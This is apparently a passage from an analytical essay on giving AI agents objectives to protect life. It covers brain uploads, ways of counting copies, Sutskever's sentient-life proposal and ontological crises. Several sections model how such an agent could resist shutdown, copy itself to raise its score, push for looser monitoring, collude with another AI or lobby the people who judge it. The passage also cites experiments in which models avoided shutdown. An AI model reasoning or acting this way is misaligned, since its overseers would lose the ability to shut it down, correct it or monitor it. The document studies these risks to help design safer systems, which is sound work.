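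Present computers are nowhere near this efficient. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, and they mention a leading AI chip that holds 288 gigabytes. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. If each chip drew a kilowatt, together they would use 4.5 to 9 megawatts, at least 45,000 times as much as a resting person. Efficiency would have to double about sixteen times to bring this down to a person's level. The estimate uses simplified neurons, so a faithful emulation might need more. But people also need farmland, housing and transport, so uploads could become cheaper to support before they used as little power as a human body.

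The agent might skip scanning and emulation entirely if it could pass off a language model trained on someone's diary as an upload. A test based on behaviour would encourage this, and the response to Eon's video shows how easily a convincing body can lead people to overestimate the brain model behind it.

### Copies, persons and years

A designer who includes uploads has to decide what to count. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. They also expect that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains, so they argue that extra life should be measured in subjective time, the time that passes for the mind, rather than clock time.

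Suppose an agent has a budget of 10,000 for one calendar year. Scanning a new person costs 90, memory for each running upload costs 9, and the processing for each subjective year costs 1. These prices are invented, though Zanichelli and colleagues do report that memory and the links between chips limit large simulations more than processing does. The agent can spend the whole budget in any of these ways:

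| Plan | Individuals | Distinct persons | Subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan 1 person and run 991 copies at normal speed | 991 | 1 | 991 |
| Scan 100 people and run each at normal speed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scan 10 people and run each 901 times faster | 10 | 10 | 9,010 |

An AI that counts individuals would favour the copies, one that counts distinct persons would favour the hundred different people, and one that counts subjective years would favour the ten fast minds. Each plan also comes last under one of these units. Most people would probably prefer the hundred different people, but that plan produces the fewest subjective years.

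The number of distinct people depends on when copies become different people. Copies start to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. If the designers decided that a year of separate experience made a copy a new person, an upload running 901 times faster would reach that point in under ten hours. The agent could turn one person into thousands this way, much as it could turn one bacterium into many species.

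Subjective years are harder to fake, but counting them doesn't measure what happens in them. The agent could reset an upload every night and have it live the same day 365 times. That would count as a full year under the objective, though the upload would remember none of it.

A paused upload resembles a frozen embryo, except that restarting it might take only a moment. If stored files count, a paused upload scores one as an individual, and also one as a distinct person if no other copy of that person counts. The agent in the example could then buy 111 scans, spend the remaining 10 on disks, and outscore the second plan without running any uploads. If only running uploads count, pausing one for a minute's maintenance looks like a death, and losing its file while it is paused doesn't immediately lower the score. If the agent counts subjective years, an upload scores zero while paused but can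 make up the lost time by running faster later. A century-long pause might therefore leave the agent's final score unchanged, even though everyone the upload knew could be dead by the end of it.

Counting every life that begins would be worse than any of these. Shulman and Bostrom warn that commercial pressure could lead companies to often erase minds and replace them with newer ones, resulting in enormous numbers of short lives and deaths. An agent scored on lives begun would do this even without commercial pressure.

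### Whether an upload would have a mind

The case for protecting uploads usually relies on substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on how its parts interact and not on what they are made of. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects this view but sets out the best-known argument for it. According to this argument, replacing one neuron in someone's brain with a chip that does exactly what the neuron did leaves the person's experience the same. If this is repeated until the whole brain is made of chips, the experience doesn't change at any step, so it concludes that the final brain must be conscious too.

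The argument depends on the chip doing everything the neuron did. Neurons also respond to hormones, consume fuel, repair themselves and affect the cells around them. A replacement that did all of this might have to be very like a living cell. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this kind of objection. He thinks consciousness probably depends on the brain's work of keeping the body alive, and compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet.

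The philosopher Evan Thompson ties mind to life even more closely in *Mind in Life* (2007), drawing on the theory of autopoiesis. A bacterium swimming towards sugar treats some things as good for it and others as bad, because it has to keep producing itself. Thompson sees minds as richer forms of the same activity. On this view, an upload without a living body would have neither life nor a mind, and it would not be a mistake to give it no weight in an AI's objective.

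The replacement argument is strongest against someone who thinks silicon could never support a mind. It gives weaker support to the claim that a particular upload has one, because an emulation copies a brain only at some chosen level of detail, and someone who accepts substrate independence can still doubt that the level is sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which details matter, including the role of cells other than neurons.

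Asking the upload whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question. One respondent in the biostasis survey observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. It would presumably say it was conscious for the same reason, so even a critic of substrate independence would expect that answer.

### When digital minds outweigh people

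Replacing the life objective with one about minds would not remove the pressure on humans. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might qualify by needing less to live on, running faster or feeling more intense pleasure. If well-being consists of satisfied preferences, designers could give them preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A "super-patient" would have higher moral status than a human, so its interests would count for more even when they were no stronger than a human's. Shulman and Bostrom treat this possibility as more controversial than super-beneficiaries.

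*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper doesn't distinguish between digital minds outweighing people individually and outweighing them through numbers. The original paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals, but one of its main reasons for expecting them is that digital minds could be very numerous. The distinction doesn't matter to an agent that adds everything up, but it does matter if claims are compared person by person, because a billion small claims might then never outweigh one large one.

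Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity. They don't conclude that people should give way to digital minds, and they recommend planning in advance which kinds to create.

If software has no weight in the life objective, the agent has no reason to replace anybody with an upload. The separate rule protecting digital minds could then be a constraint that forbids the agent to delete or alter an existing upload without consent, or to scan anyone who hasn't agreed. The constraint would also have to guarantee uploads some running time, because otherwise the agent could pause them all forever. The agent shouldn't obtain consent itself, since it could copy whichever upload was most likely to agree.

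The rule could cover every emulation made from a scan of a human brain. This would protect some models that have no mind, but the agent couldn't gain by making more of them. Other people could still make a billion copies of themselves, and each copy would be a mind entitled to running time, so the law would need to limit copying as well as the agent's objective doing so. The rule would also miss digital minds that weren't copied from a brain.

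## An AI that counts itself and its copies as alive

An AI whose objective is to protect or promote life might itself be a digital mind. If its test for life or sentience includes AIs, it has to count itself, and some people see this as an advantage.

### Sutskever's proposal

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever argued that companies should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically" (beings that can feel). He thinks this AI may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient.

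Sutskever's evidence is that people feel some sympathy for other species, and that mirror neurons fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same thing. He explains this by saying that brains model others with the circuits they use to model themselves, because that is most efficient. If an AI did the same, its concern for itself might extend to everything else that feels.

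But it's possible to model someone very well without caring about them, as a good con artist does. Sutskever concedes that human empathy for animals may not be big enough, and it coexists with factory farming. People also tend to feel most for those who resemble them. If an AI's concern spread in the same way, it would reach other AIs before humans.

Sutskever also does not claim to know how to build such concern into an AI. He finds it mysterious that evolution made people care so reliably about their social standing, since the body has no sensor for it. He considered the idea that evolution tied such desires to fixed places in the brain, but rejected it because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

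Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, trillions or even quadrillions of them, so caring about sentient life may be a poor criterion if the aim is for humans to keep some control. In a simple sum, a trillion AIs would outweigh eight billion people if each AI counted for more than 1/125 of a person, and a quadrillion would do so if each counted for more than 1/125,000.

Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion, but he thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He said that capping the power of the strongest AI would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He added that if a powerful enough system cared for sentient life single-mindedly, "we might not like the results", and suggested that perhaps nobody should build an agent that pursues one reward without limit. People tire of one reward and turn to another, which is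 a little like the diminishing returns in the budget example.

He could see things going well "for quite some time" if the first several very powerful AIs cared for sentient life. The only stable long-term answer he offered was for people to become part AI through brain implants, and he said he didn't like it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $7 billion but that its work remained a mystery.

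### Other views about whom to count

A stricter view is that the collective well-being of humans is the only thing a powerful AI can safely value for its own sake. The AI would still treat animals well if people wanted it to, but animals and AIs would matter to it only as long as people cared about them.

The best argument for this view uses a hypothetical AI that meets a civilisation of 10³³ simulated minds that want to take the Earth apart for building material. If the AI adds up everyone's interests, it will side with ten billion humans only if each simulated mind counts for less than 10⁻²³ of a person. A weight that small would give a digital mind no real protection in any ordinary case.

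Critics reply that animals and digital minds can't rely on humans to care about them. They argue that nobody would accept an AI that served only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it, in the hope that those people would care enough about everyone else. Humans' treatment of farm animals gives even less reason for hope. The critics want designers to include the interests of animals and digital minds directly in the AI's objective. Unlike Sutskever's proposal, theirs doesn't depend on an AI's fellow feeling, but it has the same problem when digital minds become very numerous.

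Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, also want digital minds to flourish, and they think humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be sentient and, even if it were, probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. If they are right, Sutskever's argument could fail at either step.

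Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns the biosphere for fuel and builds galaxies of puppet shows. The vaguely human puppets never say quite the same thing twice, but nobody is there to enjoy the shows, and the AI feels nothing. An AI scored on a learned measure of lifelikeness might count the puppets as a great success.

### Whether such an AI would be alive

Sutskever's objective needs a test for sentience, which the definitions of life don't supply. An AI told to protect life could still count itself as alive, depending on the definition and on how much of its own upkeep it does.

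| | Autopoiesis | Self-reproduction with variation | NASA definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that a company runs | No | No: the company copies it, normally without variation | No |
| An AI that copies and retrains itself on rented computers | No | Arguable, as for a virus | No |
| An AI that also runs the mines, factories and power stations it needs | Arguable: it makes its parts but has no clear boundary | Yes | No, if "chemical" excludes machines |

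The AI in the middle row could copy its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, to another computer. It could then train the copy a little further, and copies made from it would inherit the change. This seems to be self-reproduction with variation, although the computers carry out much of the process, as a host cell does for a virus.

According to Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, says present AI systems have none of the biological mechanisms associated with survival, bodily experience or homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions steady.

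These differences matter now, but a designer shouldn't rely on them to exclude AIs permanently. A program that moved its work between servers to keep them cool, and bought electricity before its account ran out, would have a crude form of homeostasis. If the objective rewarded that, an AI would have a reason to add it.

### Asimov's robots

Isaac Asimov described an AI reclassifying itself in his 1974 story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him". His robots follow three laws in strict order of priority:

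1. A robot must not harm a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction.
2. It must obey human beings, unless that would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the others.

In the story, the manufacturer wants to introduce robots on Earth, where they can't sensibly obey everyone because they will meet children, criminals and fools. Its director of research therefore designs a series of robots, all named George, that can learn whose orders they should obey. The laws refer to human beings without defining them.

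While in storage, George Nine and George Ten decide that a robot should prefer the orders of educated, principled and rational people, and should ignore superficial physical differences such as skin colour or disability. Since they are themselves educated, principled and rational, and being made of metal is a physical difference, they conclude that they are human in the sense that matters and that their own orders come first.

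Each criterion is sensible for choosing among humans but causes trouble when applied to robots, which nobody had in mind when thinking about whom to obey. Yudkowsky's examples from ancient Greece have the same limitation, because nobody then was on life support.

The Georges' conclusion also gives a robot's own survival a higher priority. Its survival normally comes under the Third Law, so a human can order it to destroy itself. Once the robot counts as human, its survival comes under the First Law, which no order can override.

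### How survival becomes part of the goal

Almost any agent with a goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it usually can't pursue the goal afterwards. Survival is then only a means to the goal, so the agent has no reason to object if people offer to replace it with something that would pursue the goal better.

An agent that counts itself has a further reason. Let G₁ be the good it expects for everything else it counts if it keeps running, and G₀ the good it expects if people shut it down, including whatever a replacement would do. Suppose it runs as n copies, each with weight w, and stored or replacement AIs don't count. It accepts shutdown only if

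G₀ > G₁ + wn.

If w is zero, the agent accepts any replacement that does more good. If w is positive, the replacement must do better by more than wn, and the agent can raise that threshold by making copies of itself. For example, if each copy counts for one hundredth of a human life, a hundred copies count as much as one person.

Counting one's own life doesn't always lead to this. People who value human life normally include their own, and some still risk it to save others. But an AI, unlike a person, could make a thousand copies of itself before deciding, and it would count each copy as a life.

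Setting w to zero wouldn't guarantee that the agent accepts shutdown, because it might wrongly believe that it would do more good than any replacement. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some AI models acted to avoid shutdown or replacement. Owain Evans found that claims of consciousness change how models behave, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI #161 Part 2*.

Copying also increases the amount of life the AI counts when nobody is threatening to shut anything down. Some malaria charities save a child's life for roughly $5,000, or about $83 per year of life if the child lives another 60 years. An AI that gave each running agent one hundredth of a person's weight would rather fund agents if it could run one for less than 83 cents a year. Running an agent that produced one word a day might well cost less than that.

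### Thirty thousand agents

Some companies already run enough copies of their models for even a small weight to matter. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents (running copies of a model, each working on a task) were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.

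Suppose a future AI with a life objective ran on such a platform and counted each agent as one hundredth of a person. The figure is invented, but it might seem modest to someone who thought there was a small chance that agents could feel. Shutting down the platform would then count as much as 300 human deaths. The AI would oppose a shutdown for urgent security repairs unless it expected the repairs to save the equivalent of more than 300 people.

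Ordinary operation could look even worse. If each agent ran for an hour (another invented figure), 720,000 would finish every day. An AI that counted each finish as a death would record the equivalent of 7,200 human deaths a day, and would have a reason to keep agents running after they had finished their work. An AI that counted only the number running at each moment wouldn't object, as long as a new agent started whenever one stopped. It also wouldn't object to replacing all 30,000 with a different model, if the new agents counted equally.

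The AI could also come to see human supervision as a harm. Mint reports that monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. If people ended an agent's run after every block, the AI would count the equivalent of more than 210 deaths for the month. It would then have a reason to want looser monitoring, even if every block had prevented some harm. By contrast, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists people's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track.

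The result changes completely if copies of one model count as a single being. Assume, for simplicity, that all 30,000 agents use the same model.

| What counts, at one hundredth of a person each | Loss from shutting down the platform, in human deaths |
|---|---|
| Each running agent | 300 |
| Each model that is running somewhere, with no copies elsewhere | 0.01 |
| Each model that is running somewhere, with copies elsewhere | 0 |
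| Each model whose weights exist, running or not | 0 |
| Each model that is running somewhere, after the AI has retrained every agent slightly differently | 300 |

Counting each model, rather than each copy, as one life removes most of the resistance to shutdown. This view of what an AI is has some appeal, because every copy starts with the same weights, and people don't usually think that a novel dies when someone closes one copy. But copies do different work and accumulate different records of it, and it is unclear when they become separate individuals, as it is with uploads. An AI could also evade the rule by changing each copy just enough to qualify as a new model, as the last row of the table shows.

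A company could make shutdown less final by saving every agent's record along with the model's weights. At about four megabytes of text each, 30,000 records would take up 120 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. The company could later restart each agent roughly where it left off. Whether the AI still had a reason to resist shutdown would depend on whether stored agents counted as alive, as with paused uploads.

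### Excluding the agent by name

The most direct fix is to state in the objective that the AI and its copies count for nothing. This removes wn from the shutdown condition and eliminates any reward for making exact copies.

It is hard to decide what still counts as a copy. The AI might train a successor with a different design, or a smaller model that learns from its answers. If the rule counts each successor as a new being, building a million of them advances the AI's objective as much as copying itself did before.

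Two AIs could also get around the rule by helping each other. Suppose each excludes itself but counts the other, again at one hundredth of a person per agent. If each starts 1,000 copies of the other, both scores rise by 10. Each would also have a reason to resist the other's shutdown. They wouldn't need to communicate, since each raises its own score by copying the other, whatever the other does.

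Excluding all AIs solves both problems and follows from giving software no weight in the life objective, but it leaves some gaps. For example, the Australian company Cortical Labs sells a computer that contains living human neurons. An AI running partly on such computers might count the neurons toward its objective, so the exclusion should cover any living parts of an AI's hardware.

### No credit for what the agent creates

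A different rule would let an AI count other beings, including other AIs, but not any it had created. This would block the two AIs' arrangement, since each would have created the copies it would be counting. If the rule applied to all living things, an AI would get no credit for replanting a forest, as with synthetic cells, so designers would probably limit the rule to digital minds.

An AI can cause other AIs to be created without making them itself. It could persuade a company to start more copies, or do its work so well that customers demand them. Mint also reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If Claude does a quarter of the work on the next Claude, it is not obvious whether it created its successor. The rule would need to deny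 credit for any AI whose existence the agent had significantly influenced, which might soon include nearly all AIs.

The agent also didn't create itself. If people started the 30,000 agents, an AI using this rule would still count all of them and would still treat the shutdown as 300 deaths. If one of the agents had started the other 29,999, it would count only itself. The designers would therefore need to exclude the agent itself as well.

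An agent that gets no credit for creating minds still needs a rule for how to treat them once they exist. If its objective gives them no weight, it can create and delete them as it likes. If its objective counts deleting them as a loss, it gains nothing by creating them but will resist when people want to switch them off. Designers might therefore need separate thresholds for creating and destroying minds.

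### Leaving the verdict to others

The Georges went wrong partly because the manufacturer let them decide who counted. Designers could instead have people decide whether an AI is alive or sentient, and make the agent accept the answer.

That works only if the AI gains nothing from a favourable answer. If a committee can raise each agent's weight from zero to one hundredth of a person, persuading the committee is worth 300 points to the AI on Anthropic's platform. Lobbying would probably be the easiest way for the AI to raise its score. The AI could also train its successors to sound more sentient.

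Suleyman makes a similar criticism of how companies already train AIs. He complains that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing the values the company wants Claude to have, includes speculation about Claude's inner life. Claude then produces language that reflects those ideas, and he calls it circular to treat that language as evidence of an inner life. Business Today quotes him as writing that "there is no neutral self-expression of what an AI system is".

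He is right that this makes Claude's statements weak evidence of consciousness. Training an AI to deny having feelings would make its denials equally weak evidence. People deciding an AI's status would need other evidence, such as findings about how it works internally. Even then, they might disagree as much as they do about uploads.

The safest version always gives AIs zero weight in the agent's score, whatever the committee decides. A finding that some AIs were sentient would instead change the laws for people and companies, and the constraints on the agent. For example, companies might have to save an agent's record before switching it off. The agent would gain no points from such a finding, though it might still seek one if the new rules helped it in some other way.

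The committee should also be independent of AI companies, because a finding that their products were sentient could be very expensive for them. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access to its internal systems so they can verify its safety practices. Evaluators with similar access could examine whether its models are sentient.

### Whether the repairs wrong the AI

If an AI is a moral patient, meaning a being that can be wronged, each of these repairs may wrong it. Excluding it by name resembles raising a child to believe that everyone's life matters except the child's own. Giving it no credit for what it creates may lead it to place no value on minds it has made, even if they can suffer. Leaving the verdict to people lets those who benefit from its work decide whether it has any claim against them, and humans have often judged such questions badly when slaves or animals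 were doing the work.

Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as aligning AI with its own. Counting AIs as alive in the objective wouldn't necessarily achieve this. An AI could raise its score by filling data centres with idle agents, without showing that any of them needed anything.

One reply to the charge of wrongdoing is that an AI with no concern for itself loses nothing it wants, just as good parents put their children first without feeling oppressed. But parents have interests of their own and can refuse some demands, whereas the AI's designers would have made sure it never wanted to. People who accept mistreatment because they were raised to can still be wronged.

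There is also a practical objection to excluding AIs. "All sentient beings except AIs" is a more complicated idea than "all sentient beings", and an AI that had learned to care about others might come to see the exception as arbitrary. It might then decide that people who hadn't tried to find out whether it could suffer were unfit to control it. It could decide this even if it felt nothing, since it would be judging how they had acted under uncertainty. This somewhat supports Sutskever's view that concern for all sentient beings would be easier to make robust.

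Excluding the AI from its own count looks less arbitrary as a rule about conflicts of interest. A judge can't hear a case in which she has a stake, but the law still protects her. Similarly, a rule could bar an AI from counting itself while the law limited what its owners could do to it. This answers most of the moral objection if those protections exist. Without them, a sentient AI would give its own interests no weight, and nothing would protect it from the decisions of others.

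## When the agent's picture of the world changes

The boundary cases so far would be a problem for an agent even if its understanding of the world never changed. A capable AI will also revise its theories. It may discover that the things its objective refers to don't exist, or that they come in kinds its designers didn't know about.

### Vital forces and crystals

In 1900 a biologist could have told a machine to protect whatever contained a vital force. Vitalism, the view that living things contain something ordinary matter lacks, still had able defenders. *Vitalism* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1998) names the embryologist Hans Driesch as the most notable of them. Driesch separated the first cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a complete larva. He knew of no machine that could be cut in half to make two working machines, so he concluded that something he called an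 entelechy directed the embryo's growth.

Biologists gave up the idea of a vital force gradually, as chemistry explained more of what cells do. Students sometimes learn that Friedrich Wöhler refuted vitalism in 1828 by making urea, a substance found in urine, from a chemical that didn't come from an organism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a cartoon version of history. Many chemists already thought life was a matter of chemistry, and some researchers went on developing vitalist theories well into the twentieth century.

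Because viruses reproduced and mutated, many researchers took them for very small organisms. Stanley (1946), in *The isolation and properties of crystalline tobacco mosaic virus*, recalls that this became harder to believe around 1930, when filters with graded pores revealed the sizes of viruses. Some were larger than the smallest accepted organisms, and others were smaller than some protein molecules. He says it was already obvious that nobody could draw a sharp line between living and non-living things.

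Stanley's 1935 crystals made the difficulty hard to ignore. Luna, in *Part V*, tells the possibly apocryphal story that Stanley began with nearly a ton of infected tobacco leaves and ended with a few grams of needles. Weight for weight, the crystals were about 500 times as infectious as the juice they came from. Sceptics doubted that the crystals were the virus, and Stanley thought this was mainly because of the old idea that viruses were alive. He answered with experiments showing, for example, that heat and strong acid destroyed the crystalline protein and its infectivity at the same rate, and that he could reverse the loss of infectivity caused by formaldehyde.

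Stanley's first description of the crystals was wrong. He reported a protein, but in December 1936 a British group reported that the virus also contained nucleic acid, which carries its genes. An AI that had rewritten its definition of life in 1935 to include a self-copying protein would have had to rewrite it again within two years.

People who stopped believing in entelechies, the nonphysical principles that vitalists thought animated living things, still counted dogs and oaks as alive. They kept feeding their dogs because their concern had never depended on the theory. An AI's concern might depend on it if its designers had written the theory into its objective.

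### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to model the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new model that lacks the objects its goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it has nothing to apply that definition to.

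A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor input, since its sensors stay the same when its picture of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and sensor input is only a proxy for it. An agent scored on camera images of live animals could get a high score by playing recordings in front of its cameras.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U give the value of each state in the old model. A map φ takes a state of the new model and returns probabilities over the states of the old one. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

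(U∘φ)(s) = Σₒ φ(o|s) U(o).

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants each model to be usable in place of the other, so he adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. To predict what happens if it takes action x in a new state, the agent can translate the state with φ, predict the result with the old model, and translate that prediction back with ψ. If the maps are good, the answer will be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see.

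He measures disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q),

which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows when Q gives a low probability to something that P considers likely. Write Tˣ for a model's table of what action x does in each state, A for its table of what the agent sees in each state, and 0 and 1 for the old and new models. The agent looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

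Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. The best result of ten runs follows.

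| New place | Old place it maps to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, partly because the two old places that share the middle were both worth nothing. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the middle place would now be worth 0.503. The third decimal is arbitrary, because the corridor is symmetrical and a mirror-image map with the two probabilities swapped would fit equally well.

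De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He invites others to find a better one.

### Half a point for a virus

A hypothetical example shows what the method might do to a life objective. The agent's old model contains two kinds of thing, living (worth 1) and non-living (worth 0). The agent observes only whether a sample multiplies in a dish. Living samples multiply in 90% of tests, and non-living samples appear to multiply in 10% because of contamination.

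The new model adds viruses, which multiply only if the dish contains host cells. If half the dishes do, a virus multiplies in half the tests. To keep the example short, consider only the term D(A₁‖A₀φ), which compares what the two models expect the agent to see. Let p be the share of "living" that φ assigns to a virus. The divergence is zero when the old model's prediction matches the new one:

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.5.

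Each virus therefore earns half a point, though nobody chose that value. If 70% of the dishes had contained host cells, p would have been 0.75, so the moral weight of a virus would depend on how a laboratory stocks its dishes.

If an agent counts individuals and is constrained by carbon, half a point per virus particle is more than 10²⁰ times the weight at which the agent would start to prefer virus particles to people, even though half a point may sound like a cautious compromise.

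The number is also easy to misread, because a probability of 0.5 normally means that the agent doesn't know something and could find out. Here the agent may know everything about viruses and still have to decide how much they matter.

### The diamond maximiser

Life is a vague idea, and a more precise goal might survive a change of theory. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, poses the problem of describing a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

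Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build an agent to make diamonds, and the agent can only represent worlds made of indivisible atoms. Experiments then reveal protons, neutrons and quantum effects. The agent can't represent the right explanation, and the simplest one left may be that it is in a world of atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. It will then try to make diamonds in the supposed world outside the computer, and its goal will no longer cover the diamonds that people can see.

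Letting the agent imagine other kinds of world doesn't help if its goal still mentions only indivisible carbon atoms. Let p be the probability it gives to worlds that contain them, V(a) the diamond it expects from action a in those worlds, and c the fixed score it gives all other worlds. The expected score is

p·V(a) + (1 − p)·c,

and the difference between two actions a and b is p[V(a) − V(b)]. As long as p is above zero, its size has no effect on which action wins. The agent may be almost certain that indivisible carbon doesn't exist, and it will still plan entirely for the case in which it does.

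A vitalist machine would be in the same position. If it were 99.9999% sure that entelechies didn't exist, it would act on the one-in-a-million chance that they did. It might go on protecting horses, because that is where any entelechies would be. But it would give a sick horse whatever treatment would work if an entelechy ran its body, even though it thought the horse almost certainly needed antibiotics.

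Ideally, the agent would conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and would count such nuclei instead. Getting an agent to do this is the utility rebinding problem, which has no generally accepted solution. De Blanc's map is an attempt to solve part of it.

Rebinding also raises questions that didn't arise under the old goal. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds and slowly decays into nitrogen. A programmer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have had a view about whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital stipulates that carbon has six protons and any number of neutrons, which is harmless when the goal concerns diamonds.

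The same step can do more harm with "person". Someone who redefines a person as a brain with certain regions and abilities also decides whether chimpanzees are people, perhaps while thinking only of humans. Chimpanzees have smaller frontal lobes than humans, and they feel empathy but don't have human language, so the answer depends on which regions and abilities the new definition requires. Redefining life in terms of its parts has the same effect. For instance, a test that required ribosomes counted mitochondria as alive.

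A real AI would probably not model a horse atom by atom, so a discovery in physics might not change its idea of a horse. Retraining is likely to cause problems sooner. Suppose designers find the internal pattern that a neural network uses to represent living things and connect the objective to it. The next version of the network may use a different pattern, or several, and the designers will have to locate the representation again and recheck the connection.

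### Options that don't fit human concepts

De Blanc's agent redescribes things that already existed. A very capable agent might also create options that don't fit human concepts well. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer points out that a human author can't describe an option that humans can't conceive of, so he instead imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants.

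In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the nests to spear them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may do anything except alter the Ant Hill, which is a "sacred concept". They fill the galaxy with laboratories that protect ants on Earth, but they never take an ant to another planet, even though the ants might have liked to spread.

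A third group of humans sets up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides, after some controversy, that a few ants should travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. Ants able to understand such a trip would have to be so different from actual ants that their wishes might not be evidence of what actual ants want.

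An agent with a life objective could face each of these difficulties. If it treats existing organisms as sacred, it would protect them from redesign but might also refuse to help a coral adapt to warmer water. If it asks what people would think of a new form of matter if they could understand it, it has to invent part of the answer.

The analogy is strongest for an AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Humans can learn, write things down and reason about subjects they have no intuition for, so with help they might be able to judge a superintelligence's proposals. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible but sees no reason to be confident, and he notes that after a century of quantum physics people still have little intuition for it.

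### Asking people

The obvious response is for the agent to ask its programmers when it is unsure how to apply its goal. Using De Blanc's map, it could stop and ask whenever a new state is split between old states of different value, instead of taking the average. It would then ask about the virus, which was split between something worth 1 and something worth 0. It wouldn't need to ask about the middle of the corridor, because the two old places it was split between had equal value.

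This would catch the virus in the example, but not a case where the map gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If 90% of the dishes had contained host cells, the map would have classed viruses as entirely living, and the agent would have had no reason to ask. The objective must also tell the agent who its programmers are, and that definition can also stop matching the agent's picture of the world. If "programmer" meant a certain arrangement of indivisible atoms, the agent may be unable to find one after learning that atoms are divisible.

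People's answers also depend on what they know at the time. A virologist in 1934 might well have told the agent that tobacco mosaic virus was a tiny organism, and been much less sure two years later. The agent should therefore treat an answer as open to revision and take no irreversible action based on it.

People also disagree about what life is. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) collected definitions of life from 68 researchers, each in three sentences or less. Three language models rated how far each pair of definitions agreed, and the team averaged the ratings and grouped the definitions. They found a continuous landscape of themes and suggest that biologists should stop treating life as a yes-or-no category. That suggestion goes beyond the evidence, because opinions about a thing can vary smoothly even when the thing itself has a definite nature. Opinions about water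 probably did before anyone knew its formula. But the study is good evidence that an agent would get different answers depending on whom it asked.

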